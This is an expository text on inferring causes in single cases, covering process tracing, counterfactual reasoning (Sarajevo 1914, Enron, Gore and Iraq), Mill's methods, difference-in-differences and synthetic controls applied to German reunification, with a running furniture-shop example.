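| Elimination of alternatives | Few people survive this poison unaided, and the patient took no antidote | The number of visitors stayed the same |

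The easiest first step is often to check the support factors. If only one salesperson works at Alder on most days, nobody can hand over a customer, and the owner can reject the explanation without looking at any sales slips.

Eliminating alternatives is powerful if the list of alternatives is complete, but we can rarely know that it is. Suppose the owner assigns a probability of 30 percent each to the salaries, the houses and a cheaper supplier, and keeps 10 percent for something nobody has thought of. Ruling out the houses and the supplier raises the probability of the salaries to 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance that the cause is something nobody has thought of.

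Cartwright offers no formula for combining the five kinds of evidence, but points out that randomised experiments also require judgement about whether their assumptions hold. Cartwright also denies that a causal claim about a single case always needs a comparison. Juries, for example, convict people without first finding a similar case in which the defendant behaved differently.

### Whether each step caused the next

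The philosopher Rosa Runhardt thinks this kind of evidence often leaves out the most important part, which is whether one event caused the next. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, sets out this objection, which Runhardt published in 2015, and tries to answer it. Runhardt's example is a study of the Second Chechen War by the political scientist Kristin Bakke. Bakke found evidence that foreign fighters arrived in Chechnya, that schools and training camps followed, and that insurgents then adopted more radical tactics such as suicide bombing. For Runhardt, this does not show that the camps led to the bombings, because the insurgents might have turned to suicide bombing without them.

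The same could be true at Alder. Pay changed, staff began to share customers, and sales went up. The sales slips can prove that the sharing took place. But perhaps the new houses made the shop so busy that staff had to help one another, and sales rose because more people were coming in. Then every step in the owner's story would have happened in the right order, but the owner would be wrong about why staff shared customers and why sales rose.

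Breaking the story into smaller steps doesn't remove the difficulty, because each step needs a causal link to the next. It can also make the whole story less certain. If the story has five links and each has a 90 percent chance of being causal, independently of the others, the chance that all five are causal is 59 percent.

Runhardt proposes looking for similar enough cases in which the supposed cause was absent, such as conflicts that foreign fighters never joined. Wang replies that wars and other complex events nearly always differ in some way that matters, so good matches are hard to find. Wang also thinks Runhardt has missed another source of evidence. Even if a causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, evidence for it need not come only from other cases. Different causes tend to produce different versions of the same outcome, so an investigator can examine the outcome's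 details for evidence of what caused it.

A government that sets up a new institution very quickly has probably not consulted the public at length, so speed suggests that a small elite was in charge. The pattern of deaths gave John Snow similar evidence when he investigated a cholera outbreak in London in 1854, as López and Bowers describe. Many people believed that bad air caused the disease, but Snow suspected the water from a pump in Broad Street. A workhouse next to the pump had 537 inmates, only five of whom died of cholera. The inmates breathed much the same air as their neighbours, but the workhouse had its own well. If bad air had caused the deaths, many more of them should have died.

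### The small print of the crime laws

Wang's main example is Vesla Weaver's study of the harsh crime laws that the United States Congress passed between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argues that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a new issue, as a way to regain control over racial policy. The two rival explanations are that politicians were responding to rising crime, or that they were responding to voters who resented the civil rights movement. All three explanations predict harsher laws, so Weaver looks at which laws politicians proposed, when they proposed them and who was behind them.

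Between 1965 and 1969, members of Congress introduced nearly 100 measures against taking part in riots. Yet property crime was increasing most, and crime was rising fastest in rural areas. Politicians who only wanted to reduce crime would have had little reason to concentrate on riots.

Conservatives also amended the Safe Streets Act of 1968, which gave federal money to the police. The original plan would have sent grants directly to cities and to local agencies serving more than 50,000 people. The amendments sent the money to state governments instead, and exempted it from the Civil Rights Act conditions that let the federal government withhold funds from agencies that discriminated. Alabama and Mississippi still barred Black people from joining the state police. Few angry voters would have known the difference between a local grant and a block grant to a state, so public resentment does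 not explain these amendments well.

The timing also fits Weaver's explanation better. Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before it became a major political issue. The public showed little concern about it until 1966, after conservatives had made their first proposals. Many of the politicians who led the campaign had earlier defended segregation, using much the same language about Black people and crime.

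In each of these arguments, Weaver names a detail that would be likely if politicians were pursuing such a strategy and unlikely if one of the rival explanations were true. Wang presents this as a way of testing a causal link. It uses the same likelihood ratio as before, but applies it to details of the outcome instead of to whether each step occurred. This partly answers Runhardt, because the details of the Safe Streets Act are some evidence of why politicians amended it, not only that they did.

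How strongly the block grants support Weaver's explanation depends on the alternatives. Weaver notes that grants to cities would often have gone to agencies controlled by liberal Democrats. So Republicans might have preferred state governments in order to keep money away from their opponents, whatever they thought about race. This motive would explain the block grants about as well as Weaver's does, though it would not explain why conservatives also removed the civil rights conditions. The block grants illustrate why evaluators need to follow the advice in the World Bank's *The Rigor of Case-Based Causal Analysis* to look for evidence that is as unique as possible to their explanation, and to be open about alternatives they can't rule out.

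Wang accepts that such tests rely on background assumptions. For example, we need some knowledge of how other laws came about to say that public anger rarely produces technical amendments about grants. So Runhardt is right that the facts of one case are not enough, but the extra knowledge doesn't have to come from a closely matched case. Anscombe's patient relied on the same kind of general knowledge.

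Alder delivers furniture, so it has a list of addresses, which the owner could map in an afternoon to see where the extra sales went. If the new houses raised its profit, a large part of those sales should have gone to the new streets. If the salaries did, sales should have risen about as much in the old streets as anywhere else.

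## Reasoning about what would have happened otherwise

A map of Alder's deliveries might show that most of its extra sales went to the new streets. The owner would still have to estimate how much Alder would have sold that year with its staff on commission, and no record contains that figure. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that an investigator who cannot run an experiment has only two ways to estimate what would have happened without the supposed cause. One is to find other actual cases that lacked it. The other is to imagine the same case without it and ask whether the outcome would still have happened.

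Fearon's reason is a piece of statistical bookkeeping. The degrees of freedom in a comparison are the number of cases, minus the number of proposed causes, minus one. For one case and one proposed cause, that gives

1 − 1 − 1 = −1

and with fewer than zero degrees of freedom, the data cannot separate the effect of the cause from anything else. The investigator has to add a case, real or imagined. Cartwright, who denies that every claim about a single case needs a comparison, would object to the word "only". But someone who has traced every step from cause to outcome can still wonder whether the outcome would have come about some other way, and it is hard to find a close match for a world war or a huge bankruptcy.

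Many historians reject imagined cases. E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games". Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, summarises the complaint that writers pick their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed, and end up confirming whatever they already believed. Levy agrees that this often happens and proposes rules to make this harder to do.

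### Changing one thing and following it through

The sociologist Max Weber advised in 1905 that an imagined case should differ from the real one as little as possible. In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin drew up a fuller set of rules, which Levy has revised.

The investigator first states the change and the outcome exactly. "If Alder had not changed its pay" could mean that Alder kept its old commission, or that it raised the commission to compete with the builders' wages. Profit might have been quite different in the two cases.

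The imagined change should be small and something that could have happened. A few hundred more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president of the United States in 2001 instead of George W. Bush, so "if Gore had been president, the United States would not have invaded Iraq" starts from a world that is easy to imagine. It is harder to imagine the world in "if the Soviet Union had been a democracy, there would have been no Cold War." Whatever might have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the peace to democracy.

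Decisions that people nearly made are good starting points. Levy thinks that options they ignored because the downsides seemed too great are not, because the investigator would have to change those people's reasons as well as their choice.

Next, the investigator works out what would have followed, using principles that also hold in other cases, because a principle made up for the occasion can support any conclusion. Levy admits that the study of international relations has few reliable laws, so investigators must often rely on looser generalisations and on documents that record what people planned to do. The predicted outcome should also be close in time to the change, since another event could intervene at every further step.

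Finally, all the assumptions have to be compatible with one another, a requirement that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. When the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to calculate how the American economy would have developed without railways, he assumed that other technologies, including the motor car, would have developed in their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Levy notes that laws or politics might have blocked the railways and not the cars, but that is another assumption that Fogel's readers would need to know about. At Alder, if the owner turned to salaries because the builders were hiring away local workers, anyone who imagines Alder with commission and the same staff has to explain why the staff would have stayed.

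A plausible change to past events may have made no difference to the outcome. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined Al Gore's beliefs, the advisers he would probably have chosen, the failures of American intelligence and public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably also have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election. Other scholars dispute this, but they cannot settle the matter by pointing out how close the election was, because that shows only how easily Gore could have won, not what he would have done as president.

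### Two explanations of Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its shares had traded at about $90 the year before. It had concealed debts and losses through partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. A few weeks before filing, it cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. *Case Studies, Counterfactuals, and Causal Explanations* (Mitchell, 2004), an article for lawyers, uses Enron to examine how people explain a single event.

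Some commentators blamed Enron's culture. The company paid people lavishly for deals that looked profitable and regularly pushed out those with the lowest ratings, so few employees wanted to report bad news. Others blamed the auditors, rating agencies, analysts and lawyers whose approval investors rely on. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts, and the main rating agencies rated its debt as a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy.

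The first explanation implies that Enron would have survived with a more cautious culture. Levy lists organisational culture among the hardest things to alter in a thought experiment, because it develops gradually along with everything else. Enron's aggressive culture had helped turn it from a pipeline company into the country's biggest energy trader. A cautious Enron might have kept running pipelines, with different staff and much less to hide. It probably would not have gone bankrupt in 2001, but it would have differed from the real Enron in so many ways that nobody could attribute its survival to culture alone.

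The gatekeeper explanation can start from a smaller change. In early 2001, Andersen took Carl Bass, a partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off its Enron work after Enron complained about him. An investigator can imagine Andersen keeping Bass on, but this may require changing more than that decision. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, and if it removed Bass to protect its fees, the investigator has to change the fees too.

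It is also unclear what would have happened next. Enron might have hired a more obliging auditor or rearranged its partnerships. It might have disclosed its losses, and the news could have brought it down sooner. Auditors can stop a company from hiding its losses but cannot undo them, and Enron had lost enormous sums on ventures such as broadband and a power station in India. The gatekeepers' failure therefore better explains how Enron deceived investors for so long than why it collapsed. The claim that the gatekeepers "caused Enron" could refer to either the deception or the collapse.

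In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, partly in response to Enron. Claims that one of its rules would have prevented the collapse are also counterfactual, and some of them fit the facts poorly.

| Rule | What would have to be true | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must disclose whether their senior finance officers have a code of ethics | Enron's executives would have behaved better with a code | Enron had a code, and its board waived it so that Fastow could run the partnerships |
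| Auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit | Andersen would have objected if it had earned only audit fees | Audit fees alone came to $25 million a year |
| The lead audit partner must change every five years | A new partner would have objected | Andersen's lead partner had taken over in 1997, so the rule would not have removed him before 2002 |

These may still be good rules. An auditor with less money at stake is probably more willing to object, and the rules apply to thousands of other companies. But the argument for them needs evidence about auditors in general, because Enron alone provides little support.

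### Whether war would have come without Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war. It is easy to imagine the archduke surviving. Another conspirator had already thrown a bomb that missed him, and Princip got his chance because the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped the car near him. Levy thinks that, on the morning of the visit, an assassination attempt was more likely to fail than succeed.

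The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that without the assassination there would almost certainly have been no world war. Germany's war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, required it to defeat France before Russia could bring its whole army to the front. But Russia was growing stronger every year, and Lebow believes that by 1917 the German generals would have had to replace the plan with a defensive one. After that, neither side would have gained much by striking first, and Germany would have taken fewer risks in any later crisis. The archduke had repeatedly opposed war with Serbia, so if he had lived, Vienna would also have kept an influential opponent of war.

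Levy finds Lebow's picture of 1917 believable, and thinks this is the problem with the argument. If a historian can see that Germany's chances would have been worse by 1917, so could the German generals, and they would have had good reason to fight before then. Lebow himself, like other scholars, thinks fear of worse chances later helped push Germany into war in 1914. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, the chief of the general staff told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still could.

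Levy calls this kind of reply a redirecting counterfactual, because it describes how history could have returned to its original course. Another trigger might also have turned up without anyone planning it. People often call the Vietcong's 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku an important cause of the United States' escalation of the war in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, then the president's national security adviser, disagreed. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if one such attack didn't happen, another soon would.

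Some invented figures show where the two sides part. Suppose the archduke survives and the danger lasts until Germany abandons its plan in 1917.

| What the world is like after June 1914 | Chance of a general war in each of the next three years | Chance of war by mid-1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious triggers are rare | 10%, 10%, 10% | 27% |
| Serious triggers are common | 30%, 30%, 30% | 66% |
| Triggers are rare at first, but Germany grows more willing to fight as time runs out | 10%, 20%, 40% | 57% |

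The last column comes from multiplying the chances of peace. In the third row, for example, peace lasts with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.43. Lebow's argument requires probabilities close to those in the first row. Europe's record gives them some support, since crises in the Balkans in 1908, 1912 and 1913 had all passed without a general war. Levy's argument requires probabilities closer to those in the third row. On his view, the earlier crises are a poor guide because the pressure on Germany was still rising.

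The historian Paul Schroeder asks how much would have had to be different for Europe to avoid the war, rather than altering one event and asking what follows. He concludes that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. This approach is a useful check on a claim that the war depended on one wrong turn. It is also easier to abuse, since anyone who lists enough obstacles can make an alternative look impossible.

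Much of the disagreement disappears once the outcome has a date. "Without the assassination, there would have been no general war in August 1914" is very hard to doubt. Austria-Hungary went to war over the assassination, and no other crisis that summer seems likely to have started a general war in time. "Without the assassination, there would have been no general war by 1918" is a much bolder claim, and "almost certainly" seems too strong for it. Lebow's argument doesn't depend on one forecast, because he describes other routes to peace besides a change in German strategy, but each of them requires several years in which nothing else goes wrong. Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to show how much depends on chance, then describe the alternative world as if chance no longer mattered.

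Even if the war of 1914 could not have happened without the assassination, that may not have been its most important cause. Levy compares the assassination to a pass dropped near the end of a close football match. Catching the pass would have won the match, but so would any of dozens of things the team failed to do earlier.

### How experts judge near misses

People who know how events turned out are bad at judging how else they might have gone. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various results were. After the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. If they believed something had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. It makes the actual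 outcome seem inevitable and every alternative far-fetched. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock described Carr's approach, in which historians study only why events had to unfold as they did, as "almost a prescription for hindsight bias".

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, moments when history might easily have taken another course. Experts who were committed to a general theory of how politics works, or who disliked leaving questions open, were more likely to reject a close call if they thought they could already explain the outcome. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably keep the peace, for instance, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in war.

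An expert with good evidence for a theory can reasonably use it to judge what would have happened otherwise. If nuclear deterrence is reliable, war over Cuba was unlikely. But Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, had already found a double standard that is harder to justify. Experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened their explanations of the past, but accepted such claims when they could defend their own failed forecasts.

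Tetlock and Lebow then tried to weaken these judgements by getting experts to imagine the alternatives in detail. They asked the experts to estimate, for each day of the two-week Cuban crisis, how likely a peaceful ending had been and how likely any of the more violent endings had been. The two answers for each day should add up to 100 percent, because the crisis had to end one way or the other. In one version of the task, the experts divided the violent endings into six kinds, depending on whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, whether it killed more than a hundred people and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. When the experts judged each kind separately, the total for violent endings was higher than when they judged them all together, and adding the chance of peace brought the sum to well over 100 percent. A similar experiment on the rise of the West to world power produced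 the same effect.

This mistake is easy to make. Suppose an expert says that on 20 October the chance of peace was 70 percent, which leaves 30 percent for everything else. The expert then pictures each of the six kinds of violent ending in turn. None seems absurd, so the expert gives each one 8 percent. The chance of violence is now 48 percent, and the total is 118 percent.

The expert's 30 percent for violence may be too low, because the expert knew the outcome and overlooked some of the ways the crisis could have gone wrong. The 48 percent may be too high, because people tend to overrate whatever they have just imagined. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why peace lasted and how it could have failed, then revising the answers until they agree. A cruder method is to scale down the 70 percent for peace and the 48 percent for violence so that they total 100, which gives 59 percent for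 peace and 41 percent for violence.

The experiment gives a reason to be wary of well-told alternative histories. Each new detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to be exactly what would have happened. A reader of a vivid account of Europe at peace in 1917 should also consider how war could still have come.

### Where the missing knowledge comes from

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree. Both depend on their assumptions, on the logic that connects causes to outcomes and on how well they fit the evidence. This is right about causal claims, which imply something about a world without the cause. But the difference in degree can be large. A historian can look for records of what the German generals said in 1914, but there are no records of a meeting they would have held in 1916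 had events gone differently.

Stating the counterfactual exposes assumptions, as Lebow (2009) emphasises, including some so familiar that nobody had noticed making them. It can also lead to new evidence. Scholars had long argued about how far Bush's beliefs and personality explained the invasion of Iraq, but few had thought of studying Gore's until Harvey asked what Gore would have done.

A thought experiment cannot test the principles it relies on. Someone who assumes that deterrence works will conclude that the missile crisis would have ended peacefully even if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites, but cannot then use this conclusion as evidence that deterrence works. Similarly, if the shop owner imagines Alder on commission and assumes that staff on commission never share customers, the owner will conclude that Alder would sell less, but only because of that assumption.

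Levy mentions one field, American football, in which people can answer such questions with some precision. Statisticians use records of past games to estimate a team's chance of winning from any point in a game. A fan who wonders what would have happened if a receiver had held on to the ball can look up how often teams won from the position the catch would have produced. Historians have no comparable records for estimating what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. The closest evidence Levy cites is a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders and found that killing the leader affected the likelihood of war.

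## Comparing the case with others like it

The failed assassinations in Jones and Olken's study are comparison cases, which lack the supposed cause and help researchers estimate the counterfactual. One well-chosen comparison case can improve on a thought experiment, but finding one is difficult, and researchers have developed increasingly elaborate ways to do it.

### Mill's two methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described several methods for finding causes by comparing cases. Two of them can work with as few as two cases. An investigator using the method of agreement compares cases that share an outcome and only one other feature, and concludes that this feature is the cause. The method of difference uses two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If only one of them has the outcome, the feature in which they differ is the cause, or part of it.

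Suppose the shop owner finds two more retailers, Elm and Fir, and fills in this table.

| | Alder | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salaries | Yes | Yes | No |
| New houses nearby | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheaper supplier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Profit rose | Yes | Yes | No |

Alder and Elm both had a good year, and salaries are the only listed feature they share. Alder and Fir differ only in how they pay their staff, and Fir's profit did not rise. Both methods therefore identify the salaries as the cause of the rise at Alder, although the salaries caused none of it. This could happen if Elm's main competitor closed that year and roadworks kept customers away from Fir. The owner's list includes neither event.

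Mill thought the method of difference worked well in a laboratory, where a chemist can add one substance to a sample and leave everything else alone. He did not think it could work for whole societies. To find out whether tariffs make a country rich, an investigator would need two nations identical except in their trade policy. Mill considered this absurd, because a nation's policies grow out of its circumstances and opinions, so two nations alike in everything else would have the same tariffs too. The method of agreement has a different weakness, because one outcome can have different causes in different places, as it did at Alder and Elm.

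The sociologist Stanley Lieberson listed further problems in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991). He argued that, when applied to only a few cases, these methods assume that a cause always produces its effect, that the outcome has a single cause, that causes do not interact and that the data contain no errors. In one of his examples, two drunk drivers run a red light. One hits a car coming from the right, while the other gets across because no car is coming. Since drunkenness and running the light are common to both cases, the method of difference rules them out and identifies the other car as the cause.

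The assumption that causes always work is particularly risky. Suppose new houses raise profit at 80 percent of the shops near them. For any two such shops, there is a 36 percent chance that profit doesn't rise at one or both, and one such failure is enough to remove the houses from the list under the method of difference. The owner's table may also contain mistakes. If each of its twelve entries has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 54 percent.

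The table can still refute some strong claims. If its entries are correct, Elm shows that a shop can have a good year without new houses nearby, and Fir shows that new houses don't guarantee one. But the owner can't learn from either fact how much the salaries contributed at Alder.

### Subtracting one change from another

In some ways the best comparison for Alder is Alder itself a year earlier, when it had the same building and many of the same staff. But this comparison attributes the whole $0.6 million to the salaries, including any part that came from other changes that year. The owner can try to remove that part by subtracting the change at a shop that kept its old pay scheme, such as Cedar, which paid commission in both years.

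| Profit in millions of dollars | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Cedar | 1.1 | 1.4 | +0.3 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(2.6 − 2.0) − (1.4 − 1.1) = 0.3

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It doesn't require the two shops to be equally profitable, because any advantage Alder has in both years, such as a better location, cancels out in the subtraction. So does anything that raises both shops' profits by the same amount, such as a good year for furniture.

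The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the new salaries Alder's profit would have changed by as much as Cedar's did. This is false here because Alder would have gained $0.6 million anyway. The owner cannot observe what Alder would have gained, but can check whether the two shops' profits moved together in earlier years. If they did, parallel trends are more believable, though new houses near only one of the shops could still end the pattern.

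"Moved together" is also ambiguous, because it can mean changing by the same dollar amount or by the same percentage. Cedar's profit rose by $0.3 million, or 27 percent. If Alder's had also grown by 27 percent, it would have been about $2.55 million, and the estimated effect would be roughly $50,000 instead of $300,000. Two years of figures are not enough to show whether dollars or percentages are the better guide.

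The choice of comparison shop matters even more. Dogwood also kept commission, and its profit fell from $1.7 million to $1.6 million. With Dogwood in place of Cedar, the estimate would be $0.7 million. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) points out that researchers often defend such choices by saying informally that two places are similar. Card and Krueger, for instance, used Pennsylvania as the comparison when they studied the effect of a higher minimum wage on fast-food jobs in New Jersey. Neighbouring states may well be a good match, but a researcher with several plausible neighbours could pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

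### A comparison made of several cases

The synthetic control method replaces that choice with a rule. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003, in a study of the cost of terrorism in Spain. It compares the case of interest with a mixture of several other cases, which may resemble it more closely than any one of them does.

Cedar, with a profit of $1.1 million in the first year, was much smaller than Alder. Hazel, another shop on commission, made $2.3 million and was a little bigger. An average that gives Cedar a weight of 0.25 and Hazel a weight of 0.75 comes to exactly $2.0 million, the same as Alder. If Hazel made $2.9 million the following year, the same mixture would come to

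0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 2.9 = 2.525

and the estimated effect of the salaries would be 2.6 − 2.525, or $75,000. That is closer to the truth than the estimate from Cedar alone, but a match on one figure from one year could easily be luck.

In a real application, the researcher matches many years and several characteristics at once. Suppose case 1 experienced the event and cases 2, 3 and so on did not. The researcher gives each comparison case *j* a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to one. The researcher then chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

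Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *v<sub>h</sub>* (*X*<sub>*h*1</sub> − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* *X<sub>hj</sub>*)²

Here *X<sub>hj</sub>* is the value of characteristic *h* in case *j* before the event, so each bracket contains the mismatch between the real case and the mixture on one characteristic. The number *v<sub>h</sub>* says how much that mismatch matters. Researchers usually give more importance to characteristics that help to predict the outcome, which they can test on data from before the event. After the event, the estimated effect in year *t* is the gap between the real outcome and the mixture's:

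*Y*<sub>1*t*</sub> − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* *Y<sub>jt</sub>*

The rules about weights keep the estimate within the range of what the comparison cases did. Regression, a more familiar method, also amounts to a weighted sum of the comparison cases, but it allows negative weights. In the study of German reunification described below, regression would give Greece a weight of −0.09 and Portugal −0.08. Faster growth in Greece would then lower the estimate of how West Germany would have done without reunification, which is hard to justify.

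Abadie puts most weight on how closely the mixture matches the real case over a long period before the event. Many unmeasured things affect a country's economy, and a mixture that differs from the country in those respects is unlikely to match it for thirty years. But with only a few years of erratic figures and many comparison cases, some mixture will probably fit by chance. If no mixture fits well, Abadie advises against using the method.

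A researcher can also choose the weights, and even publish them, before seeing what happened after the event. This prevents the researcher from trying different comparisons until one gives the desired result.

### West Germany without reunification

West and East Germany reunified on 3 October 1990, when income per person in the West was about three times that in the East. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller estimated what reunification cost West Germans in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (2015). They considered 16 other industrialised countries for the comparison, and the method gave a positive weight to five of them.

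| Country | Weight |
|---|---|
| Austria | 0.42 |
| United States | 0.22 |
| Japan | 0.16 |
| Switzerland | 0.11 |
| Netherlands | 0.09 |
| The 11 others | 0 |

The next table compares pre-reunification West Germany with this mixture, with Austria alone, and with the average of all 16 countries. The averages are the corrected figures from Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller's *Erratum* (2025).

| | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Austria | Average of 16 countries |
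|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (dollars) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 15,038 |
| Trade as a share of GDP (%) | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 35.3 |
| Inflation (%) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Adults with secondary schooling (%) | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 44.4 |

Austria was the most similar single country, but it was poorer and traded much more. The mixture matched West Germany closely on everything except inflation, which had very little influence on the weights. When Klößner et al. (2018) repeated the calculation with different software for *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, GDP per person had 84.5 percent of the total importance and inflation had 0.5 percent.

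GDP per person in the real and synthetic West Germany was almost identical from 1960 to 1990. For about two years after reunification, the real one did slightly better, which fits reports of a boom in demand. Then it fell behind, and the gap kept growing. Abadie and colleagues estimated an average loss of about $1,600 per person per year from 1990 to 2003, or 8 percent of 1990 income. By 2003, the synthetic West Germany was about 12 percent richer than the real one. A 2011 draft of the study, which used a slightly different set of countries, estimated the average loss at $1,400, or 7 percent.

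The result does not depend much on the exact weights. *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023) used a version of the method that spreads the weights across all 16 countries, with some weights negative, and produced practically the same path for the synthetic West Germany. In this version the loss grew from $1,166 per person in 1995 to $4,356 in 2003. Rich countries' incomes tend to rise and fall together, so different mixtures of countries can give the same answer.

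The gap measures the combined effect of everything that affected West Germany after 1990 and did not affect the mixture in the same way. Reunification was by far the largest such event, and it is hard to think of another that could have lowered income by 8 percent. But the method can't separate reunification from a smaller shock that occurred at about the same time. An investigator needs evidence from inside the case to tell them apart, such as records of how much money went from West to East.

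### Pretending that something happened elsewhere

A gap of 8 percent is weak evidence of an effect if the method often produces gaps that large where nothing happened. Researchers check for this with placebo tests, named after the dummy pills in medical trials. Abadie and colleagues first pretended that reunification had happened in 1975. They built a new synthetic West Germany from earlier data and found no noticeable gap after that date.

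They then pretended that each of the other 16 countries had been the one to reunify, and built a synthetic version of each from the rest. Some of these countries are impossible to match. Switzerland, for example, was the richest country in the group for most of the period before 1990, and no average of poorer countries can be as rich. Its gap would be large both before and after 1990. The researchers therefore divided the typical size of each country's gap after 1990 by its typical size before. (They measured typical size by squaring each year's gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root.) West Germany's ratio was about 16, the highest of the 17.

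The p-value is the share of countries whose ratio is at least as high as West Germany's, counting West Germany itself:

*p* = 1 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.059

With 16 comparison countries, the p-value could not have been lower than 1 ÷ 17, or 0.059, however large the loss. Second place would have given 2 ÷ 17, or 0.118. Researchers often call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is 0.05 or less, and reaching that would take at least 19 comparison countries.

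This p-value is also harder to interpret than the 1 in 70 for Muriel Bristol's tea. Fisher put the cups in random order, but nobody chose at random which country would reunify, and for most countries it is unclear even what the placebo event would be. Abadie asks, "France would reunify with whom?" The p-value is best read as a ranking, which shows that West Germany departed from its past pattern more sharply than any of the 16 other countries.

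### Austria's share of the loss

Comparison cases have to be unaffected by the event, but reunification may have affected Austria. West German companies may have invested in East Germany instead of Austria. If this made Austria poorer, it also made the synthetic West Germany poorer, and the real loss was larger than the estimate. Dropping Austria would avoid the problem, but the remaining countries match West Germany less well.

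*The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps Austria and estimates both effects together. Here is how this works with invented numbers. Suppose reunification cost West Germany $2,000 per person and Austria $500. Austria has a weight of 0.42 in the synthetic West Germany, and suppose West Germany has a weight of 0.3 in a synthetic Austria. The two gaps would then be

West Germany: −2,000 − 0.42 × (−500) = −1,790

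Austria: −500 − 0.3 × (−2,000) = +100

Austria seems to have gained from reunification because it is partly compared with West Germany, which lost even more. A researcher sees only the estimated effects, −$1,790 for West Germany and +$100 for Austria. But these estimates come from two equations with two unknowns, and solving them recovers the true losses of $2,000 and $500. The solution is only as good as the weights, and it assumes that reunification did not affect any other country in either mixture.

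Klößner et al. confirmed that West German income fell significantly below that of its synthetic counterpart, but found that this result depended on including the United States. The United States had a weight of 0.22 in the synthetic West Germany, so its economic boom in the 1990s raised the synthetic income. Whether West Germany would have shared in that boom without reunification is a question about economics that the match before 1990 cannot settle. Klößner et al. also found that changing the order of the variables in the data file could alter the weights. This made almost no difference to the main result but substantially changed several of the checks on it.

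### The argument about prices

In 2025 Francis's *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"* raised a further criticism of the German study. The GDP figures, which the study described as adjusted to 2002 prices, had not been adjusted for inflation. Abadie and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published a correction that August. The percentage effects did not change, because dividing the actual and synthetic series by the same price index leaves their ratio the same. When Abadie and colleagues adjusted the data before choosing the weights, the weights barely changed, with Japan's falling from 0.16 to 0.15.

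In the charts in *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025), West Germany still comes first in the placebo ranking, but its ratio is around 4 instead of 16. Prices in 1960 were about a quarter of what they were in 1990, so adjusting for inflation magnifies small mismatches from the 1960s and shrinks the gaps after 1990. West Germany's match before reunification had looked unusually good partly because the early years were measured in unadjusted dollars, which made every mismatch look small.

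Francis also objects that adjusted figures depend on which year's prices a researcher uses, since this changes how rich the countries look relative to one another. Francis repeated the study with each year from 1960 to 2003 as the reference year, and the p-value was below 0.10 in only 8 of the 44 versions. With 16 comparison countries, the p-value falls below 0.10 only if West Germany ranks first, so it ranked lower in the other 36. This seriously weakens the claim that its departure was exceptional. It weakens the claim that West Germans lost income less, because a country can rank second or third and still have a large gap.

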